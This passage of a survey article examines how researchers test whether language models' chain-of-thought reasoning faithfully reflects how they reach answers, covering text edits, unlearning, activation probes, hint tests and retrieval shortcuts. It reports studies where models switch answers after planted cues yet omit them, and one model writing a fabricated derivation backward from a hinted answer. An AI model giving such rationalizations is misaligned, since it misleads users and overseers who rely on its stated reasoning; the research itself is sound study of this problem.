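The 2023 model is now obsolete, but the CASE experiments on ARC-Easy and the medical exam tests by Afolabi and colleagues showed that newer models also often give the same answer to easy or familiar questions when the explanation is changed.

Resck and colleagues offer the best evidence that models ignore mistakes in their reasoning when they can recall the answer. They tested four open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on the same exam questions in eight languages. The models know less in languages with little training text. If recall lets a model ignore its reasoning, then editing that reasoning should change the answer more often in those languages, but only on questions that test knowledge.

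The results mostly fit. On questions about medicine, religion and general facts, replacing one word of the reasoning with its opposite shifted the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Among knowledge questions with usable responses in both languages, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. For mathematics and logic questions, which a model has to work out in any language, the counts were much closer, at 73 and 40. Only 35% of the Yoruba responses were usable, compared with 97% of the English ones, so the comparison covers an unusual selection of questions.

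An unchanged answer is hard to interpret if the model can also reach that answer from memory. For example, a model that has memorized that people use wind to make electricity can still answer correctly when someone corrupts that step in its explanation. It may have relied on the written step the first time, in which case the test wrongly labels the explanation unfaithful. Or it may have relied on memory both times, in which case the label is correct.

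A model that notices and corrects the error also keeps its answer, even though it has read its reasoning closely. Some edits contain no real error. Lanham and colleagues judged that their procedure produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may have given the model no reason to change its answer.

A changed answer can also mislead, because text can override an answer it did not produce. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, show this with questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. They took correct answers from five small models and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or edited it slightly so that it implied the opposite answer. The ellipsis changed 2% to 14% of the answers, depending on the model, while the misleading reasoning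 changed 52% to 78%. An inserted-mistake test alone would have made the models' reasoning look fairly faithful, even though they usually gave the same answer without it.

### Problems with cutting, rewording and filler

Early answering can wrongly suggest that an explanation is unfaithful when the model completes the missing steps without writing them. If the reasoning stops after "Heating air unevenly makes wind", a model can supply the fact about electricity itself and choose the same option. The full text might still accurately describe the steps the model takes, whether or not it writes them out. Lanham and colleagues accept this, noting that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful.

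A badly placed cut can also cause a miss. Suppose the reasoning begins by discussing erosion to rule it out. If the text stops before the rejection, it seems to favour "erosion prevention", and the model may switch to that option because the fragment is misleading.

In the 2023 experiments, rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy on nearly every set, which is evidence against hidden information in the wording. But a model that ignores its reasoning passes this test automatically, so the result is weak evidence about ARC. Rewording can also produce a false positive if the paraphrase alters the meaning. Resck and colleagues found that their paraphrases changed answers about twice as often as their one-word mistakes did, and they treated paraphrasing as another way of corrupting the text.

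Filler text is the least natural of the edits. Accuracy on OpenBookQA dropped slightly as the row of ellipses got longer, and Lanham and colleagues suspect that such text was rare in the model's training data. An answer may therefore change because the format is unfamiliar, even if the original reasoning had no influence on it, and the test would then miss an unfaithful explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a single ellipsis because earlier work had found repeated filler less reliable. The test can also wrongly flag a faithful explanation, since a model that used its written steps may be able to work through them internally when given only dots.

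Even when reasoning text clearly affects the answer, the model may not be following it as an argument. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested this with models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on questions harder than those in ARC. A model wrote the reasoning, and then the same model or another answered with that text in its input. The table gives the accuracy of one combination of models on 1,500 questions from the exam set MMLU-Pro.

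| Reasoning text in the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% |
| Groups of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Original | 84.2% |

The text raised accuracy on these questions by 34 points. Shuffling its sentences lowered accuracy by less than one point, and scrambling its words still preserved more than half of the gain. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little difference, and Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no help. Wang and Wei conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the words and short phrases in the reasoning, rather than from the order of the steps.

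A reader who sees "heating air makes wind, and wind makes electricity" assumes that the second step builds on the first. A model's answers might improve as much if "wind" appeared near "electricity" anywhere in the text. In school science, shuffling sentences is a weak test of whether the model uses the link between the steps, because two facts often support a conclusion equally well in either order.

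### Erasing a step from the model's weights

Deleting a sentence from the reasoning leaves the same knowledge in the model. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove it from the weights:

1. The model writes its reasoning, and a program splits it into sentences.
2. Further training makes the content words of one sentence less likely. It changes only the part of the network that is thought to store facts, and a penalty discourages changes to the model's other output.
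3. The altered model answers the question directly, without writing any reasoning.
4. The researchers return to the original model and repeat the process with the next sentence.

If y is the original answer and y*(i) is the answer after erasing step i, the two scores are

hard score = 1 if y*(i) ≠ y for at least one step i, and 0 otherwise

soft score for step i = p(y | original model) − p(y | model without step i)

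The hard score applies to the whole chain, and the soft score shows which steps mattered most. The altered model answers without reasoning, so the test covers only questions to which the original model gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

The table shows how often the answer changed on up to 250 questions from each set, and the results of inserting a mistake into the written reasoning.

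| Model | ARC-Challenge, step erased | ARC-Challenge, mistake inserted | OpenBookQA, step erased | OpenBookQA, mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 16% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 31% | 69% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 32% | 60% | 36% |
| Phi-3-mini | 39% | 28% | 46% | 38% |

Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests on the text alone may underestimate faithfulness, and they treat their own figures as a lower bound. They give two reasons why the answer might not change even when the explanation is faithful. The training may have failed to erase the step, or the model may know several good arguments and need only one of them. For example, a model that has lost the link between wind and electricity might still know about generators driven by moving air.

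The figures are a lower bound only if every changed answer reflects the loss of the right knowledge. Tutek and colleagues checked this in two ways. They found that the altered models' accuracy on a general exam barely changed, and that in the ARC and OpenBookQA experiments the models kept between 96% and 99.5% of their answers on 20 other questions from the same set.

Those percentages are for erasing one step, but the hard score counts a chain as faithful if erasing *any* step changes the answer. The chains had about five steps. Llama-3.2-3B kept 96.1% of its other answers on OpenBookQA, so if the changes were independent, five erasures would change the answer to an unrelated question 1 − 0.961⁵ = 18% of the time. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, the figure is 8%. The estimate is rough because some of the 20 questions may need the erased fact, and the same fragile questions may change each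 time. Most of the effect (69% and 40%) would remain, but some of the changed answers are probably errors caused by general damage to the model.

Steps that state the answer cause another kind of error. If the last sentence says that the answer is electricity production, training against its words may only make the model less willing to choose that option. In an example from the study, erasing the step that stated the prediction lowered the prediction's probability, as did erasing two steps of background information. A stricter test would erase only the facts, not the concluding sentence, and check whether the answer changes.

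Tutek and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini, a small language model, compare the reasoning that models wrote before and after a step was erased from them. On ARC-Challenge, 76% to 85% of the new chains supported a different answer. They take this as evidence that the erasure affected the models deeply. But they had selected cases where the erasure changed the answer the model gave after reasoning, so most of the new chains could be expected to support a different answer.

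People were poor at identifying which steps affected the model's answer. Participants rated how well each of 100 steps supported the answer, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the soft score.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes anything, researchers may be able to find that answer in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the prompt. Cox and colleagues looked for it at the last word of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of yes-or-no questions, none from science exams.

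They averaged the activations over 500 training questions per set, separating those the model went on to answer "yes" from those it answered "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The cosine similarity between w and a new question's activations x predicts the answer. Cox and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. Every model had an AUC of at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and about whether an action is socially acceptable. AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where reasoning improved accuracy most, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

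A predictable answer isn't necessarily one that the reasoning failed to influence. To test for a causal effect, Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations at every word they wrote:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α steers the answer towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". Steering along w changed more answers than steering equally hard in random directions perpendicular to w. This held for every combination of model and question set, and the gap was widest for the larger models.

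The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. On one sports question, the steered model justified its wrong answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model gave correct premises and then drew the opposite conclusion. However, a language model classified 108 of 200 sampled steered responses as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Steering evidently damaged the reasoning in many cases as well as redirecting it.

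Steering can also make an answer look more settled than it was. Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may sometimes have forced the word "yes" directly instead of changing an earlier decision. They suggest stopping before the answer begins. Steering that has no effect is also inconclusive, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction or the wrong part of the network.

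The probe can wrongly flag an explanation as unfaithful when early recognition is part of the reasoning. A model given text about an iPhone at Iwo Jima may represent "impossible" at once, because it has learned that iPhones came decades later. If it then writes that iPhones came decades later, the explanation follows the decision but still describes the basis for it. The words most closely associated with the probe's direction support this reading, since they included general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. The probe can also miss an early decision if the model encodes its answer in a form that a single direction can't capture.

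Results are mixed for models trained to reason at length. For GPT-OSS-20B, Cox and colleagues could predict answers well only on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any of the four sets. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different decision, whether a model would call an external tool. They could often predict the decision before the model wrote any reasoning, and steering reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. The reasoning that followed often justified the reversed decision.

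Difficulty seems to matter here as it did in the editing tests. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares probes of the model's activations with a monitor of its written reasoning. On the broad exam set MMLU, the final answer could be predicted from the activations from the start, long before it was evident in the text. On harder questions, the answer emerged in the activations and the text at a more similar pace.

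In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) find that a model's answer often becomes stable in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Later steps do not change the answer's probability, and stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Editing one of those later steps would make the whole chain look unfaithful, even if the earlier steps had determined the answer.

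Multi-hop science questions would suit this kind of test. Researchers could turn each answer option into a true-or-false statement, such as "differential heating of air can be harnessed for electricity production", and check whether the answer can be read from the activations before and after the model writes each fact. If the answer became readable only after the model had written both facts about wind, and corrupting either fact then changed the answer, the model would be unlikely to have used the word "harnessed" as a shortcut.

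## How far the faithfulness tests can be trusted

Tests that delete facts, corrupt reasoning or erase knowledge can give different results for the faithfulness of the same explanation. Researchers can't check which result is right, because nobody has a record of why a language model gave its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that a human judge would have to understand how 7 billion parameters interact to produce one prediction. Gold explanations don't help either, because agreement with them measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

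### Making a model whose reason is known

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, get around this by changing the facts stored in a model. For the question of whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood, they create two versions of a model. Both store the fact that Eastwood has seven children, but the first stores that Baldwin has three and the second that he has four. Both should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that says Baldwin has three children is therefore faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

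The researchers then give both explanations to one version of the model and see which of them a faithfulness test scores higher. They call the result causal diagnosticity:

D = (1/N) × Σ d, over all N pairs of explanations

Here d is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0 if the unfaithful one scores higher. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect test would get 1.

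Their multi-hop task has 200 questions based on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. GPT-4o wrote the altered facts and the explanations, and the researchers checked them by hand. In the main experiments, they "edited" the model by stating the new facts in its prompt.

Four of the tests they compared are versions of the edits to reasoning text described in the last section. Their graded form measures how far the probability of the answer falls, and their yes-or-no form checks whether the answer changes. In a fifth test, simulatability, a smaller language model guesses the answer with and without the explanation. The last test, Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP, checks whether the same input words influenced the answer and the explanation.

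| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B, yes-or-no form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler text | 0.682 | 0.585 | 0.495 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.542 | 0.402 | 0.485 |
| Early answering | 0.468 | 0.435 | 0.488 |
| Rewording | 0.448 | 0.525 | 0.510 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.442 | 0.488 | – |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.438 | 0.658 | – |
| Simulatability | 0.502 | 0.512 | – |

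Only the filler text test clearly beat chance for both models. Zaman and Srivastava report that no other test significantly beat chance on this task, although one test's score of 0.658 on 200 questions looks well above chance. That test scored 0.438 with the other model, so it would still be hard to rely on.

Many published studies count only whether the answer changes. Scored this way, all four editing tests performed at chance and mostly gave both explanations the same verdict. In an earlier version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper, which counted such ties as failures, the yes-or-no filler test scored the faithful explanation higher in only 5% of multi-hop pairs.

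That earlier version was also more pessimistic, concluding that every test often failed to beat chance. Its graded filler test scored 0.515 and 0.470 on the multi-hop task. On a simple fact-checking task, the filler score for Gemma rose from 0.280 in the earlier version to 0.893 in the published one. According to the published paper, results depend heavily on how the score treats a *rise* in the answer's probability after the corruption, which may explain some of the change. Other researchers should confirm a ranking that changes this much before anyone relies on it.

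Filler text may also have come first for a reason that limits its use. Its score is the probability of the answer given the explanation, minus the probability when dots replace the explanation. If two explanations are equally long, as in the example about children, the second term is the same for both, so the explanation that makes the answer more probable scores higher. Here that is likely to be the faithful one, because the other contradicts a fact in the prompt. But a post-rationalized explanation usually contradicts nothing. The two facts about wind can make "electricity production" just as probable whether or not the model used them, so a test could do well on this benchmark and still fail to detect post-rationalization.

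The method also assumes that the edited fact determined the answer. As a check, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often the edited model assigned lower perplexity to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It did so nearly always on fact-checking, somewhat less often on the multi-hop task, and less than half the time on a task about capital cities. Even when an edit works, the model might answer "no" because seven is a lot of children, without using Baldwin's number, in which case the two explanations would be about equally faithful.

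### Whether the tests measure only consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank make the more basic objection that the common tests change a model's input text and compare its output text without examining the process in between. They argue that such tests measure only self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs agree with one another. (Explanatory consistency@K is different because it compares explanations across questions.) They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations through separate pathways that happen to agree.

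The comparison of existing tests covered 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows the share of two models' explanations that counted as faithful when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65% | 58% |
| Inserted mistakes | 58% | 0% |
| Filler text | 57% | 0% |
| Early answering | 53% | 0% |
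| Rewording | 47% | 100% |
| Planted hints | 1% | 100% |

GPT-2, a weak early model, rarely changed its answer when the text was altered. The rewording and hint tests count an unchanged answer as faithful, while the early answering, filler text and inserted mistake tests count it as unfaithful. GPT-2 therefore scored 100% on some tests and 0% on others.

The range from 1% to 65% for Llama 2 is weaker evidence against the tests than it seems, partly because they don't all assess the same text. The inserted-words test scores explanations written after the answer, while the others score reasoning written before it. Llama 2 also did no better than chance on this task, with 32% accuracy on three possible labels, and explanations of guesses are a poor basis for comparing tests.

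Still, the problem also appears in more recent work. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two newer faithfulness scores to choose which of a model's explanations to include as examples in a prompt. The scores disagreed substantially, so the choice of score affected which explanations were selected and how much they helped.

Parcalabescu and Frank designed CC-SHAP to get closer to the model's inner workings. It hides random subsets of the input words to estimate how much each word raised or lowered the probability of the answer. It does the same for every word of the explanation, averages the results, and compares the two patterns:

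CC-SHAP = 1 − DIV(C(P), C(E))

C(P) holds each input word's share of the influence on the prediction, C(E) holds its share of the influence on the explanation, and DIV is the cosine distance between them. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the same words matter for both. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that it also measures self-consistency. Three of the measure's four scores on Zaman and Srivastava's multi-hop task were below 0.5, so measuring something closer to the model's inner workings did not by itself produce a better test.

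One reply to the objection is that a test can provide information about faithfulness without examining the model's internals. In the filler-text test, the explanation known to be faithful scored better in 68% of comparisons for Qwen, which would be very unlikely if the test's scores were unrelated to faithfulness in these cases.

Researchers can also study cause and effect without looking inside a system, as when a drug trial shows that a drug works but not how. Similarly, if corrupting a sentence changes the answer and harmless edits to it do not, the sentence affected the answer. The test doesn't show whether the model followed the sentence as an argument or reacted to a single word in it. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection is therefore strongest when an explanation is called faithful because it passed such a test. Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test answers more of the objection because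 it changes the model's weights and not the question.

### Planting a hint

Zaman and Srivastava's method can't assess a test that requires the model to write a new explanation after its input changes, because the method compares explanations prepared in advance. This excludes the hint test, the source of the best-known evidence that models' reasoning is unfaithful. It works like this:

1. The model answers a question normally.
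2. Researchers add a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is erosion prevention".
3. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

The result is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue. Questions on which the answer stays put don't count.

Turpin and colleagues popularised this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

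In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. They planted six kinds of cue in questions from the exam set MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

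These low rates do not hold for every model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

The rate also depends on what counts as a mention. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 switched answers. On sycophancy cues, which suggest an answer the user might want to hear, agreement between methods was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely above chance. Rates from studies that use different methods are therefore not comparable.

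The measured rate of acknowledgement depends even more on which text is searched. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the cue's influence and suppress it in their output. Final answers may instead omit the cue simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the cue.

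Parcalabescu and Frank note that a model may fail to mention a cue because it does not recognise it as one, so a low rate of mention does not necessarily mean that its explanations are unfaithful. Explanations that often mention the cue may still be unfaithful, because the other reasoning steps they give may have played no part in the answer.

Jia and colleagues, whose training made models mention hints more often, tested whether those mentions reflected how the models reached their answers. On arithmetic problems, they changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the model's own reasoning and measured how much each change affected the answer. After training, more of the hint's influence on the answer passed through the reasoning, so the extra mentions at least partly reflected how the models used the hint.

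### Whether reasoning can omit the hint and still be faithful

Barez and colleagues, who first published their argument in 2025, hold that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's answer without further checks. They set out four criteria for faithful reasoning:

- *Causal relevance*: altering a step affects the conclusion.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning, not on some unstated motive.
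- *Completeness*: the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the conclusion.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the usual standards, such as logical correctness.

The paper is unclear about whether a faithful explanation must be sound. It says soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but also calls the four criteria, including soundness, jointly necessary. Soundness should not be required, because a faithful explanation can be unsound, like the one for "erosion prevention".

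Reasoning that omits a decisive hint fails on completeness, and sometimes it also presents invented steps as the route to the answer. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4 and did not mention the hint. Analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4.

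Unfaithful chains of thought can undermine other research that takes them at face value. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought. It classified 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, as having methods or safety arguments that depend on the reasoning being faithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also by Zaman and Srivastava, replies that an explanation that leaves out a cause is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across many parts that work at once, so any short text must omit most of it. The paper tested three small models on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and StrategyQA. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer placed in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. In every combination, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning texts unfaithful.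 The paper then examined those texts in other ways.

Many of them passed other tests. In many combinations, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and for one model it did so in up to 60%. Erasing single steps from the weights changed the answer at least half the time for Llama-3.2-3B. These results show that the reasoning often mattered to the answer, but not that it fairly explained why the model switched.

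The paper also asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. It sampled 128 responses per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With the professor's opinion as the cue, Gemma-3-4B scored close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata or the black squares as the cue, more attempts hardly raised the score.

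The paper treats the rise as evidence that the models' single answers were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its responses would also reach 0.89 at k = 16, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. The flat curves for the other cues don't rule this out, although the paper suggests they do, because a model that almost never mentions a cue will also produce a nearly flat curve. A user would also normally read only one of the sixteen responses.

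The most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted option, x the original question, x′ the question with the hint, c the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and c′ the reasoning it wrote with it. Averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

In a made-up example, the hinted option has a probability of 0.05 with the original question and reasoning. Adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, and swapping in only the new reasoning raises it to 0.45, so the direct effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.40. With the professor's opinion as the cue, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The indirect effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect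 and sometimes smaller.

So the reasoning did influence the decision. But text that argues for an option tends to make a model choose that option, whatever led the model to write the text. If the professor's opinion led the model to argue for "erosion prevention", and that argument then raised the option's probability, the indirect effect would be large, but the reader would still not know what prompted the argument.

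Another weakness is the small model used to label whether each text mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors nearly cancel out in the overall rate, but they make individual labels unreliable, and the later experiments used those labels to choose their cases. The paper repeated the filler and erasure tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and its findings held.

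In their latest version, Barez and colleagues answer in one sentence that any notable unfaithfulness remains dangerous even if hint tests overstate it. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since the reply does not claim that all reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues still recommend written reasoning for communication and monitoring. The reply is right that leaving out the hint does not make every step of the reasoning false. But the omission is serious for a user deciding whether to trust the answer, because it hides the fact that the model would have answered differently without the professor's hint.

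### Predicting answers to altered questions

If an explanation accurately describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The question about Baldwin and Eastwood shows why that case has to be new. Both explanations lead to the answer no, so they help equally in predicting it, which is probably why simulatability scored almost exactly 0.5. But if the next question were whether Baldwin has more than three children, an observer would predict no from the explanation that cites three children and yes from the one that cites four.

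*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, applied this standard to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and driving dilemmas. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The altered question describes another patient from the same data who differs in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the altered question, with and without the explanation of the first answer. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

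gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the error rate without explanations, so an increase from 70% to 80% would be a gain of 0.10/0.30, or 33%. The best models had a gain of about a third, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points across all 18 models. The average gain varied by topic, from 6% on driving dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Between 6% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

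A sensible explanation might help with prediction even if a different model wrote it. To test this, the study replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The gains in prediction fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For Claude models, for example, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with those of other models. The study presents the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. By the same figures, though, other models' explanations delivered about nine-tenths of the gain. Those explanations can be accurate if the models decide in similar ways, but most of the predictive value evidently does not depend on self-knowledge.

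According to the study, its score stays informative as models improve, whereas hint tests become less informative because planted cues mislead stronger models less often. School science would be an exception. If a model answers almost every question correctly, an observer can predict its answers by working out the right ones, so an explanation can barely improve the predictions. The denominator of the formula is then close to zero, and a few predictions can change the score substantially.

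Altered science questions may also test knowledge that the original explanation had no reason to include. In an example that the study takes from earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader would need its estimate of the bill's weight, which even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first answer would not mention. A multi-hop version of the test would need questions that reuse the stated facts, such as what else wind can power.

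### When repeated runs disagree

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run can produce a different explanation and sometimes a different answer. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times on the same 100 examples for seven models. The scores of the existing tests varied a lot between runs, because a test's result can depend on whether one explanation includes a certain word. CC-SHAP's scores varied much less. Consistent scores are useful, but they don't show that a test measures the right thing, as CC-SHAP's results on the multi-hop task illustrate.

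Randomness can also make faithful explanations look unfaithful. In a hint test, a model may switch to the hinted option by chance. Its reasoning then rightly omits the hint, but the test counts the omission as a failure. Suppose 15% of answers move to the hinted option when the hint is present, and 3% would have moved there on a rerun without the hint. A fifth of the switches were then not caused by the hint. Researchers can correct for this by running the original question several times.

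*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated how much randomness had limited its results by calculating the gain for an ideal observer who always predicts the model's most common answer to each question. The ideal observer's gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore explains about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma.

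Herrewijnen and colleagues (July 2026) go further and argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models write about themselves. One reason is randomness. Another is that trivial changes to a prompt, such as removing a comma, can change an answer, so a changed answer after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit's meaning. A model may also ignore the altered text and answer from parametric knowledge, or refuse to answer because the text seems unnatural.

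These are good reasons to distrust a single run of a yes-or-no test, but they don't show that faithfulness is impossible to test. Researchers can repeat runs, compare meaningful edits with trivial ones, and measure probabilities instead of changed answers. The prediction study already avoids several of the problems because it took its altered questions from real data, left the explanation untouched, and measured the effect of randomness. Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude this kind of test in a footnote because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so their paper doesn't argue directly against it.

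Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that models can report on their own decisions, since a model generates its explanation like any other text, without access to a record of how it decided. Models' own explanations have a small advantage over those of outsiders, which is some evidence against at least the strong form of this doubt. Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. But they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still depends on a way to measure faithfulness.

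## Retrieved passages, citations and shortcuts in retrieval-based systems

A system that retrieves text can show its sources, so a reader can check them without relying on the self-explanations that Herrewijnen and colleagues distrust. But a passage can support an answer that the system reached in some other way. The question may have needed only one of the passages, or the answer options may have revealed the answer. The model may also have produced the answer from its training and cited a passage that happens to fit.

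### Questions that need only one passage

Much of the evidence on skipped steps comes from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that crowd workers wrote to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the standard version, a system receives these two gold paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones, called distractors. The system's F1 score measures the word overlap between its answer and the correct one.

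Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that can't combine information from different paragraphs. It runs BERT on each of the ten paragraphs separately and takes its answer from the paragraph that seems most likely to contain it. It had an F1 of 67, and the best system they compared it with had 70.

One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve was established to protect. One gold paragraph names the animal, the bonobo, and the other gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a model can find the former name without using any information about the reserve. If it then displayed both gold paragraphs, a reader would wrongly assume that the model had used the first to find the second.

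People can take the same shortcut. On 200 questions whose two paragraphs share a linking entity, graduate students had an F1 of 87 with all ten paragraphs and 82 without one of the gold ones. Min and colleagues also sorted 100 of these questions by hand:

- 27% really needed both paragraphs.
- 35% needed only one because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo question.
- 26% contained details that a reader could ignore and still find the answer.
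- 8% had never been multi-hop.
- 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Better distractors helped less than one might expect. When the researchers chose distractor paragraphs that fooled their model, its F1 fell to 47, but retraining on similar distractors raised it to 60.

The success of a one-paragraph model proves that a shortcut exists, but other models may not take it. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test for any model that reads a set of facts. They call it disconnected reasoning when a model handles the supporting facts separately and never uses one to interpret another. For a question with two supporting facts, the test works like this:

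1. Remove the first fact from the input and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put the first fact back, remove the second, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence.
4. If that answer is correct, the model could have answered without combining the facts.

The researchers split a model's F1 into two parts. For each question, they take the lower of the model's original score and its test score. The average of these is the part the model could have scored by disconnected reasoning, and they attribute the rest to combining facts. XLNet, a strong model at the time, had an F1 of 71.9, of which only 17.5 points came from combining facts. A much simpler model scored about as many points that way, so most of XLNet's lead over it came from disconnected reasoning.

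Models can also select the right explanation without connecting its parts. After training on the shortened inputs, XLNet identified the two supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91, although it never saw both at once. A system that displays the two gold paragraphs may therefore have chosen each one separately, because each matched a different part of the question.

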